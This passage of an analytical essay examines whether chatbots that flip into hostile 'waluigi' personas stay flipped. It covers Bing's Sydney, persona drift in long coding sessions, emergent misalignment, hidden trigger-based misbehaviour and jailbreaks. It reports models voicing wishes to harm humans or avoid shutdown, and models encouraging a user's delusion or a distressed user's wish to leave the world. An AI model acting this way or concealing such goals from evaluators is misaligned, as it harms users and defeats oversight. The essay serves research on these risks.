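A model may also forget evidence without deleting it. Shlomi expected most flaws in a model's updating to help the waluigi, because many small pieces of evidence are harder to keep track of than one large piece. The personality experiments by Bigelow and colleagues give this some support, since each new exchange added less evidence than the one before. If the evidence for the luigi in Hebbar's example grew only with the square root of the number of A's, the share of texts that ever contain a B would rise from 50% to about 86%. This is a large bias towards the waluigi, but about one text in seven would still never flip.

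### Pretenders who wait

The waluigi in these examples gives himself away quickly. A more patient one is harder to rule out. If a waluigi defects once in 1,000 turns on average and starts level with the luigi, his weight after 1,000 good turns is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ / (1 + 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.368 / 1.368 ≈ 27%

Good behaviour is weak evidence against a patient waluigi, which nearly always behaves well. After 5,000 good turns, the waluigi's weight is below 1% if the model can still use all of them. If the model can use only the latest 1,000, the weight stays at 27%, and the chance of a flip stays at about 1 in 3,700 per turn. At that rate, half of the unflipped conversations would flip within about 2,600 turns. The argument from limited memory is therefore much stronger for patient waluigis, because the window must be long compared with a waluigi's usual wait for good turns to lower its weight substantially.

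In reply to Hebbar, Nardo suggested that training had already eliminated waluigis who defect at random, leaving those who each wait for a different phrase before defecting. Until his phrase appears, such a waluigi writes exactly like a luigi, so no amount of good behaviour lowers his weight.

Whether he ever appears then depends on the user, whose words the martingale result doesn't cover. If such waluigis have 10% of the weight, divided equally among 1,000 phrases, a user who types one of the phrases has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a flip. A long conversation may contain several of the phrases, and a user looking for them can try many more. On this version of the argument, flips should depend more on what the user types than on how long the conversation lasts.

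Nardo also gave up the claim that flips are inevitable. Luigis can end up in other states that are almost impossible to leave, such as repeating a few words endlessly. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gives the example "the dog and the dog and the dog". According to the essay, waluigis are neither the only such states nor the most likely ones.

### Is any character good for ever?

Hebbar's example includes a luigi who will never write B. The commenter TekhneMakre questioned why a language model should give any weight to a character who stays a luigi forever. A model's predictions could instead come from rules about what a character does next, given what has happened so far. If those rules give every character at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming bad at each turn, every luigi is certain to flip eventually.

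A flip can be certain even if its chance keeps shrinking. Suppose each character has a fixed rate of defection, and the model starts with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After n good turns, the chance of a defection at the next turn is

1 / (n + 2)

and the share of conversations that reach n turns without one is

1 / (n + 1)

After 99 turns, 1% of conversations are still free of defections, and after 999 turns, 0.1%. The longer a conversation continues without a defection, the more weight this model gives to the character being good, yet almost every conversation eventually flips. A defection rate of exactly zero has no weight of its own because it is a single point in a continuous range. Giving it a weight of 20% at the start would guarantee that at least 20% of conversations never flip.

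Training data cannot easily settle which of these models is right. A character who behaves well throughout a 300-page novel might always be good or might defect once in 10,000 pages, and the novel fits both about equally well. The difference also has little effect on a 50-turn conversation, where the chance of a flip within those turns matters more than whether the chance reaches 100% in the long run.

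### Characters who change and change back

Some characters are neither luigis nor waluigis at the start. They are sincerely good, something happens to them, and they turn bad. They may later turn good again. The simplest model of this gives a good character a fixed chance of turning bad at each turn and a bad character a fixed chance of turning back. If these chances are a and b, the share of characters who are bad after n turns is

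a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ]

The table uses an invented 1% chance per turn of turning bad, with and without a 0.2% chance of turning back.

| Turns | Bad, if 0.2% turn back per turn | Bad, if none turn back |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 39% |
| 100 | 58% | 63% |
| 200 | 76% | 87% |
| 500 | 83% | 99% |
| Long run | 83% | 100% |

The two columns are almost the same for the first 50 turns. In the first column, a bad spell lasts 500 turns on average, so someone who reads only short conversations would rarely see a spell end and might conclude that they never do. Bad behaviour can therefore be common and long-lasting without being an absorbing state.

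This drift in behaviour doesn't conflict with the martingale result, because "good, then bad, then good" counts as its own source, like the customer followed by a ghostwriter.

The values of a and b depend on how often characters change in the texts that the model learned from. Three commenters on Nardo's first essay disagreed about this, though none gave counts. One argued that a good character is more likely to turn out to be deceitful than a villain is to turn good. Another named characters who seem bad but aren't, including Captain Renault, the corrupt policeman in *Casablanca* who helps the hero at the end. A third thought that stories where someone goes from good to bad and back are rarer than stories where a bad character reforms. If so, a model that no longer has access to the earlier good behaviour may assign a higher probability to a return to it.

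Characters like Renault also weaken the premise that one bad line removes all the luigis, because some luigis may be pretending to be bad. Nardo accepted this and added that there could be double agents, triple agents and so on, but guessed that their total weight is small. He also argued that a double agent would be little comfort to a developer, because it would still be deceptive and would still answer the questions that the developer wanted the chatbot to refuse.

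A luigi can remain plausible after a bad line without being a double agent, because sincere people sometimes lose their temper. Suppose a sincere assistant has 99% of the weight and snaps at the user in one reply in 1,000, while a hostile pretender has 1% and snaps in one reply in 10. After the first rude reply, the two have roughly equal weights, since 0.99 × 0.001 is about 0.01 × 0.1. If the model updates correctly and later replies distinguish the two, about half of these conversations settle on the sincere assistant.

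Real language models also give every token some probability, as a commenter on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* noted, so a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo answered that the states would be exactly absorbing at a temperature of zero. But good behaviour can also become permanent at that temperature. If a friendly reply is slightly more likely than an unfriendly one at every step, the program never chooses the unfriendly one.

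### Bing's Sydney

Nardo's main evidence that flips are permanent came from the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and users published conversations in which it became rude or hostile. In one of the best known, a user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the film wasn't out yet, and its replies became angry when the user disagreed. Nardo wrote that the published examples showed the chatbot switching from polite to rude but never back, as the argument predicts.

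Selected transcripts cannot show that hostile conversations never became polite again. Users mostly published conversations because the chatbot had behaved badly, and one that ended with an apology would have made a less striking example. Suppose 30% of hostile conversations return to politeness, and users publish 10% of those that stay hostile but only 1% of those that recover. About 96% of the published hostile conversations would then show no recovery, and a collection of 20 would have a 43% chance of including no conversation that recovered.

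Even an unselected set of conversations might be too small to show a recovery. If a hostile character has a 0.2% chance of recovering on each turn, and 20 conversations each continue for 25 turns after the flip, there is a 37% chance that none of them recovers. Users may also stop soon after a chatbot insults them, which leaves even fewer turns for it to recover.

Another imbalance arises because a chatbot starts out polite. Any conversation can include a switch to rudeness, but only one that has already turned rude can include a switch back. A fair comparison is therefore between the rate of switching per polite turn and the rate per rude turn.

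Nardo's argument relies on rude people being polite some of the time, so the absence of polite replies after a flip would also be odd evidence for it. If the exposed waluigi is such a person, some of his later replies should be polite. They should all be rude only if he stops pretending altogether, as in Shlomi's example.

One commenter had seen a different chatbot, ChatGPT, recover, though they had not tested this rigorously. They used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's restrictions, to get one harmful answer, but ChatGPT went back to refusing when they asked for more. Nardo asked how anyone could tell whether the refusals came from a luigi or from a waluigi who was pretending again.

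Under this defence, any return to good behaviour can be a pretence, so no transcript could count against the claim. But a waluigi who has resumed his pretence should still relapse more often than an assistant that has never flipped, and an experimenter could compare the rates.

Chatbots can also drift towards politeness. A commenter on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gave GPT-4 a long description of a fictional character and some sample stories. The chatbot played the part at first but soon went back to the voice of a generic assistant. This is one user's impression of one character, but it suggests that if a trained chatbot tends to fall into one state, that state may be the assistant.

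### Drift in long coding sessions

More systematic measurements of persona changes now exist, but for milder changes than Sydney's. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models keep the manner of a trained assistant during long work sessions. It used three real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with a language model, the longest of which had 9,643 turns.

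The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. Their main measure used five questions about the model as a programmer, such as which programming language was its favourite and whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (claimed a preference without qualification) to 3 (denied having preferences). For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

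For example, after filler text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it had no favourite language. After the coding session, it chose Python.

Across 23 models from 10 organisations, the difference between the two scores ranged from −0.15 to +1.00, where a positive number means the session moved the model away from the assistant's manner. The difference was at least 0.30 for 17 models. Models from the same company could vary widely. The difference was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and indistinguishable from zero for Claude Opus 4.1.

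The scores depend partly on the judge, which agreed only moderately with GPT-5 (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). However, simple features such as answer length and the number of paragraph breaks separated the answers in much the same way.

"Drift" may be a misleading word for some of these results. The session came from Claude Code, so most of the models were reading work they had not written. When a model from another company takes on the voice in such a transcript, it is responding to evidence in its prompt rather than drifting from its own character. Some of the Anthropic models had changed by the first turn, others changed only after tens of turns, and one never did. Ding and colleagues also describe the session text they used as about 30,000 characters long, which could hold only a small part of 9,643 turns. The results are therefore better evidence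 of how a model answers after reading coding work than of what happens over thousands of turns of its own writing.

The sessions do offer a realistic test of forgetting. When a Claude Code session becomes too long, the software compacts it, replacing earlier parts with a summary. Compaction might reverse a change of manner if the accumulated text caused it, or make the change worse if the old text was helping the assistant keep its original manner. Ding and colleagues compared four Anthropic models' scores before and after five compactions. The difference from the filler score grew about as often as it shrank, and no model returned to its original manner after every compaction. These 20 comparisons, all from one session, rule out a large and consistent effect in either direction, but not a small one.

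A single reminder worked much better than compaction. The researchers added a user message of about 80 tokens just before the question. It stated in one sentence what the assistant was and gave an example of a correctly formatted answer. The average score rose almost to the maximum in nearly all the models, including those that had changed most. The paper reports no measurable fading over later turns without the reminder.

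When the four Anthropic models were asked for a single line of code, the session text made their answers at least ten times as long, and the models often ignored an instruction to leave out explanations. The reminder also restored short answers that followed the instruction. The session text was not always harmful, though. When three models continued a programming task with tools, their next step was more accurate after reading a Claude session than after reading a GPT session of the same length.

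If these changes of manner were absorbing states, one short message should not have reversed them. But the message also raised the scores of models that had not changed, and Ding and colleagues describe it as a general way to make models comply, not a specific cure for drift. A user who tells a model to behave like an assistant gives it strong new evidence about who should speak next. Nardo's argument concerned a model left to continue a conversation, so recovery after a reminder shows that a model can recover, but not how often it would do so without one.

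The measured change was also much smaller than a flip. A sincere assistant could easily admit to liking Python, so nothing in the sessions ruled out the original character. Sydney's insults were stronger evidence against a polite assistant. A closer test of Nardo's claim would add the same reminder after a chatbot had insulted the user, then compare those conversations with ones that continued without the reminder.

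## What does assistant training do to the other possible characters?

A base model that receives the prompt "I have used this every day for a month, and I can say that" may continue as a customer, a copywriter or a comedian. A chat assistant usually responds to the same words in a single voice, perhaps by asking which product the user means. Part of the reason is the dialogue format, which makes an assistant's reply a likely continuation even for a base model. In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant without further training by starting the prompt with fourteen sample conversations.

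In assistant training, developers adjust the network so that the replies they prefer become more probable in dialogues with an assistant. In the mixture account, this lowers the weight of a sarcastic or careless assistant, because such a character would have given the preferred replies less often. Training also narrows the range of likely continuations, as the lower branching factor of chat models shows.

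### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their version of this account the persona selection model. A base model learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training reply is evidence about that character. To predict what training on a reply will do, a developer should ask what sort of person would give it.

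Some of the evidence is behaviour that nobody would train for on purpose. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, the experimenters started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock goal of rogue AIs in fiction. Both replies make sense if the network fills gaps in the Assistant's character using the people and machines in its training text. The paperclip example is weaker, though, because the experimenters had already supplied a character with a secret.

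An experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues also cite, is harder to explain as habit. The experimenters trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of German replies, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, so a description of the character had changed how the model played it.

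The other sources remain after training. Outside the chat layout, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" with the closing brackets and settings of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. Most of the shift in probability between sources that training causes therefore seems to occur only within dialogues.

Some effects of assistant training extend to the text a model writes for other characters. In one test, a user's message says a coin flip will decide the model's task: heads means a dice problem, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than reply as the Assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal chances. A predictor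 with no preference between the outcomes should do the same, so training had also changed how the model continues the user's words.

Marks and colleagues set out several views of what else might be shaping the text.

| View | What shapes the text besides the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing with goals of its own, since the network only runs the character |
| Router | A simple learned mechanism that chooses which character speaks |
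| Actor | Another human-like character, who is playing the Assistant |
| Narrative | The plot of a story in which the Assistant appears |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | The network itself, whose goals may be alien |

The result of the coin test is consistent with all three views. On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. On the narrative view, the network has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

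The router view matters most when a network switches personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would still get a false impression, but someone looking for signs of a lying character would find none, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

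Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They attribute some very unhuman mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the network simulating the character poorly. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to test unless someone specifies in advance which mistakes this explanation covers. They also think much longer training after the base-model stage could produce goals that belong to no character, though they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

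### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer coding requests with insecure code. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, and some answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that these models misbehaved in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure better reflects the models' general behavior.

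The persona selection model explains this as a guess about who writes such code. Most insecure code comes from careless people, not malicious ones, but repeated examples can still point to malice, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| | Competent assistant | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of an unexplained security hole in an answer | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
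| Weight after one such answer | 35% | 32% | 32% |
| Weight after two | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |

Careless programmers are nine times as common as saboteurs here, but they usually get the code right. So a training set in which every answer has a security hole looks like the work of a saboteur.

In a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The update rule predicts this, because any of the three characters would supply a security hole on request, so supplying one does not change their weights. Developers now use the same idea in "inoculation prompting", where they rewrite training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour.

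If the network updated exactly, almost all the weight would be on the saboteur, so the rates of 6% and 20% need explaining. A saboteur may answer most ordinary questions normally, and a character who sabotages only code would fit the training data just as well. The network may also update only approximately.

According to Marks and colleagues, OpenAI researchers (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in the misaligned versions. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. The misbehaviour increased when they amplified the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the bad training seems to have drawn on a character type that the model already had.

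Later work supports this in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models and raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved ones to as much as 62% by steering individual features. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing a few persona-related directions from the network's activity throughout the bad training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

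A guess about the author can account for both hostile characters and characters that aren't the opposite of a helpful assistant. Nardo's change of sign can account only for the first kind, as when a little training turned a helpful assistant into a hostile one. Marks and colleagues describe an example of the second kind, a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

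The new character is not always consistent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. The training may have changed the advice this second group gives without changing how they describe themselves, so their claim to be aligned need not be a waluigi's pretence.

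Other explanations concern the training process more than the character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models become broadly bad because training can reach that result more easily than it can make them bad in one narrow way. The broader misbehaviour could also be a side effect, if the parts of the network that training adjusts for the narrow task also affect other behaviour. Both ideas are compatible with a villainous character, which may be what makes the broad solution easy to reach.

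### Can a pretender survive training?

Nardo's third claim is that human feedback cannot remove deceptive waluigis, because they behave well while raters are watching. The mathematics of mixtures supports part of this. Feedback training often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, and its ideal result is then

P_new(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

where y is a reply, r(y) is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If P is a mixture, the weight of each source s becomes

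W_new(s) ∝ W(s) · Σ_y P(y | s) · exp(r(y) / λ)

Assistant training raises or lowers a character's weight according to the replies the character gives. If two characters give identical replies in training, their weights change by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Suppose a sincere assistant starts with 50% of the weight, a rude one with 49% and a pretender with 1%. If training removes the rude assistant, the sincere one ends up with about 98% and the pretender with about 2%. The pretender's weight has nearly doubled, but the sincere assistant is still fifty times as likely as the pretender.

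Training lowers the weight of a pretender who occasionally slips, just as many good turns in a conversation do. The claim therefore holds only for a pretender who never slips in the situations that training covers.

A commenter called cfoster0 objected that a character who never appears in training gets no reward that would strengthen it. If the model is treated as a mixture of characters, one who only pretends to be a sincere assistant does share in the reward, because it contributes to every good reply in proportion to its weight. But a real network need not contain a separate pretender that helps produce the reply. Training strengthens whatever produced the reply, and if that was the machinery for a sincere assistant, the pretender gains nothing. The objection is strong against the idea that feedback selects for waluigis, but weaker against the idea that feedback fails to remove them,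 because a character who never appears is never penalized either.

Nardo also cited a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that more feedback training made some of Anthropic's models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. The models predate ChatGPT, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It was also odd evidence for a pretender, because a pretender would have denied wanting to stay on. A sincere assistant might say it wants to stay on because it cannot help anyone once it is off.

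There is newer, more direct evidence on whether training can leave a bad character in place. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) on models that misbehave only when certain words or contexts are present. Mixing in other data, adding harmless training afterwards and using inoculation prompts all kept the misbehaviour from showing up in general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad training data. So good behaviour in general tests does not prove that the bad behaviour has gone. The researchers had trained the models to misbehave, however, so it remains open whether ordinary assistant training produces anything similar.

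### A theorem about suppressing the opposite

Lee and colleagues' theorem about luigis and their mirror images also concerns training. They multiply the components' probabilities instead of averaging them because of a condition they place on a stable whole.

Lee and colleagues score each component by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to outcomes. A component benefits from joining the whole if this score is higher when the outcomes come from the combined model than when they come from the component alone. They prove that averaging the components' probabilities can never benefit one component without harming another, while multiplying them can benefit every component if there are at least three possible outcomes. They also point out that networks add up raw scores before converting them into probabilities, which amounts to multiplying.

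The theorem requires that behaviour hardly changes, which is similar to the penalty in feedback training. But this requirement fits small later adjustments better than the large change from base model to assistant.

Another theorem compares two ways of making bad outcomes less likely. One only strengthens the luigi. The other, which Lee and colleagues call "shattering", first brings out the waluigi and then suppresses him. When both methods are allowed the same small change in the model's predictions, shattering reduces the probability of bad outcomes more. Roughly, it gives the developer another direction in which to change those predictions.

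The theorem guarantees only that the difference is greater than zero, and only to a first approximation. It also does not account for the danger of bringing out a hostile character in a real network, where emergent misalignment suggests that the effects could spread. The experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed that suppressing persona-related directions can work, but it did not test the theorem because it did not compare this with strengthening a good character by the same amount.

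### Which conversations loosen the persona?

Ordinary conversation can also move a trained model away from its default assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* measured how far the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from those of that character during conversations of up to 15 turns. Other AI models played the users.

All three models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding and writing. They moved away from it in conversations with users working through emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about whether AI is conscious. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation tended to keep a model close to the assistant character, while demands that it describe its inner experience tended to move it away.

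The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where replies fell on this scale. This suggests that a model can return to the assistant character after leaving it, although the latest message partly reflects the conversation so far. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information. After the user had asked enough ordinary how-to questions, Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it then refused a request about getting a fake passport in half of the samples.

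A model that moves away from the assistant character does not always become harmful. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A model's distance from the assistant after one reply correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next (0.39 to 0.52). Some conversations were still alarming. Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusion of having discovered a new kind of mind, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

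The experimenters then kept the activations in Qwen and Llama from falling below the assistant's typical level. Harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and performance on four tests of ability did not drop. A jailbreak that had worked 65% of the time would still work about 26% of the time after such a cut. The experimenters chose the best settings using these same jailbreaks and tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. None of the models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones.

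### Changing the characters before assistant training

If assistant training selects from characters that a base model has already learned, developers could also change which characters the base model learns. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text, partly because so many fictional AIs are villains. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that increasing the share of pretraining text about AIs behaving badly made the final assistant behave worse, and that increasing the share about good behaviour made it behave better.

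*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes building the assistant's character into the base model from the start. A language model writes short first-person reflections on ordinary training documents, following a written set of principles. The developers insert these reflections into the documents, each after a special token that marks the change of speaker. The base model learns to predict the documents and the reflections but not the special token, which should make it less likely to start a reflection unprompted in the middle of a novel.

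Later training uses the same token to introduce the assistant's replies. The aim is for the assistant to take on the character that already follows that token, so that training doesn't have to assemble one from web text. Like the new token that a commenter on Nardo's essay suggested, this token gets its meaning only from the examples. A character who comments wisely on documents could be sincere or could just say wise things when asked to comment. To distinguish the two, the examples would have to show the character acting on the principles it expresses when doing so requires giving something up.
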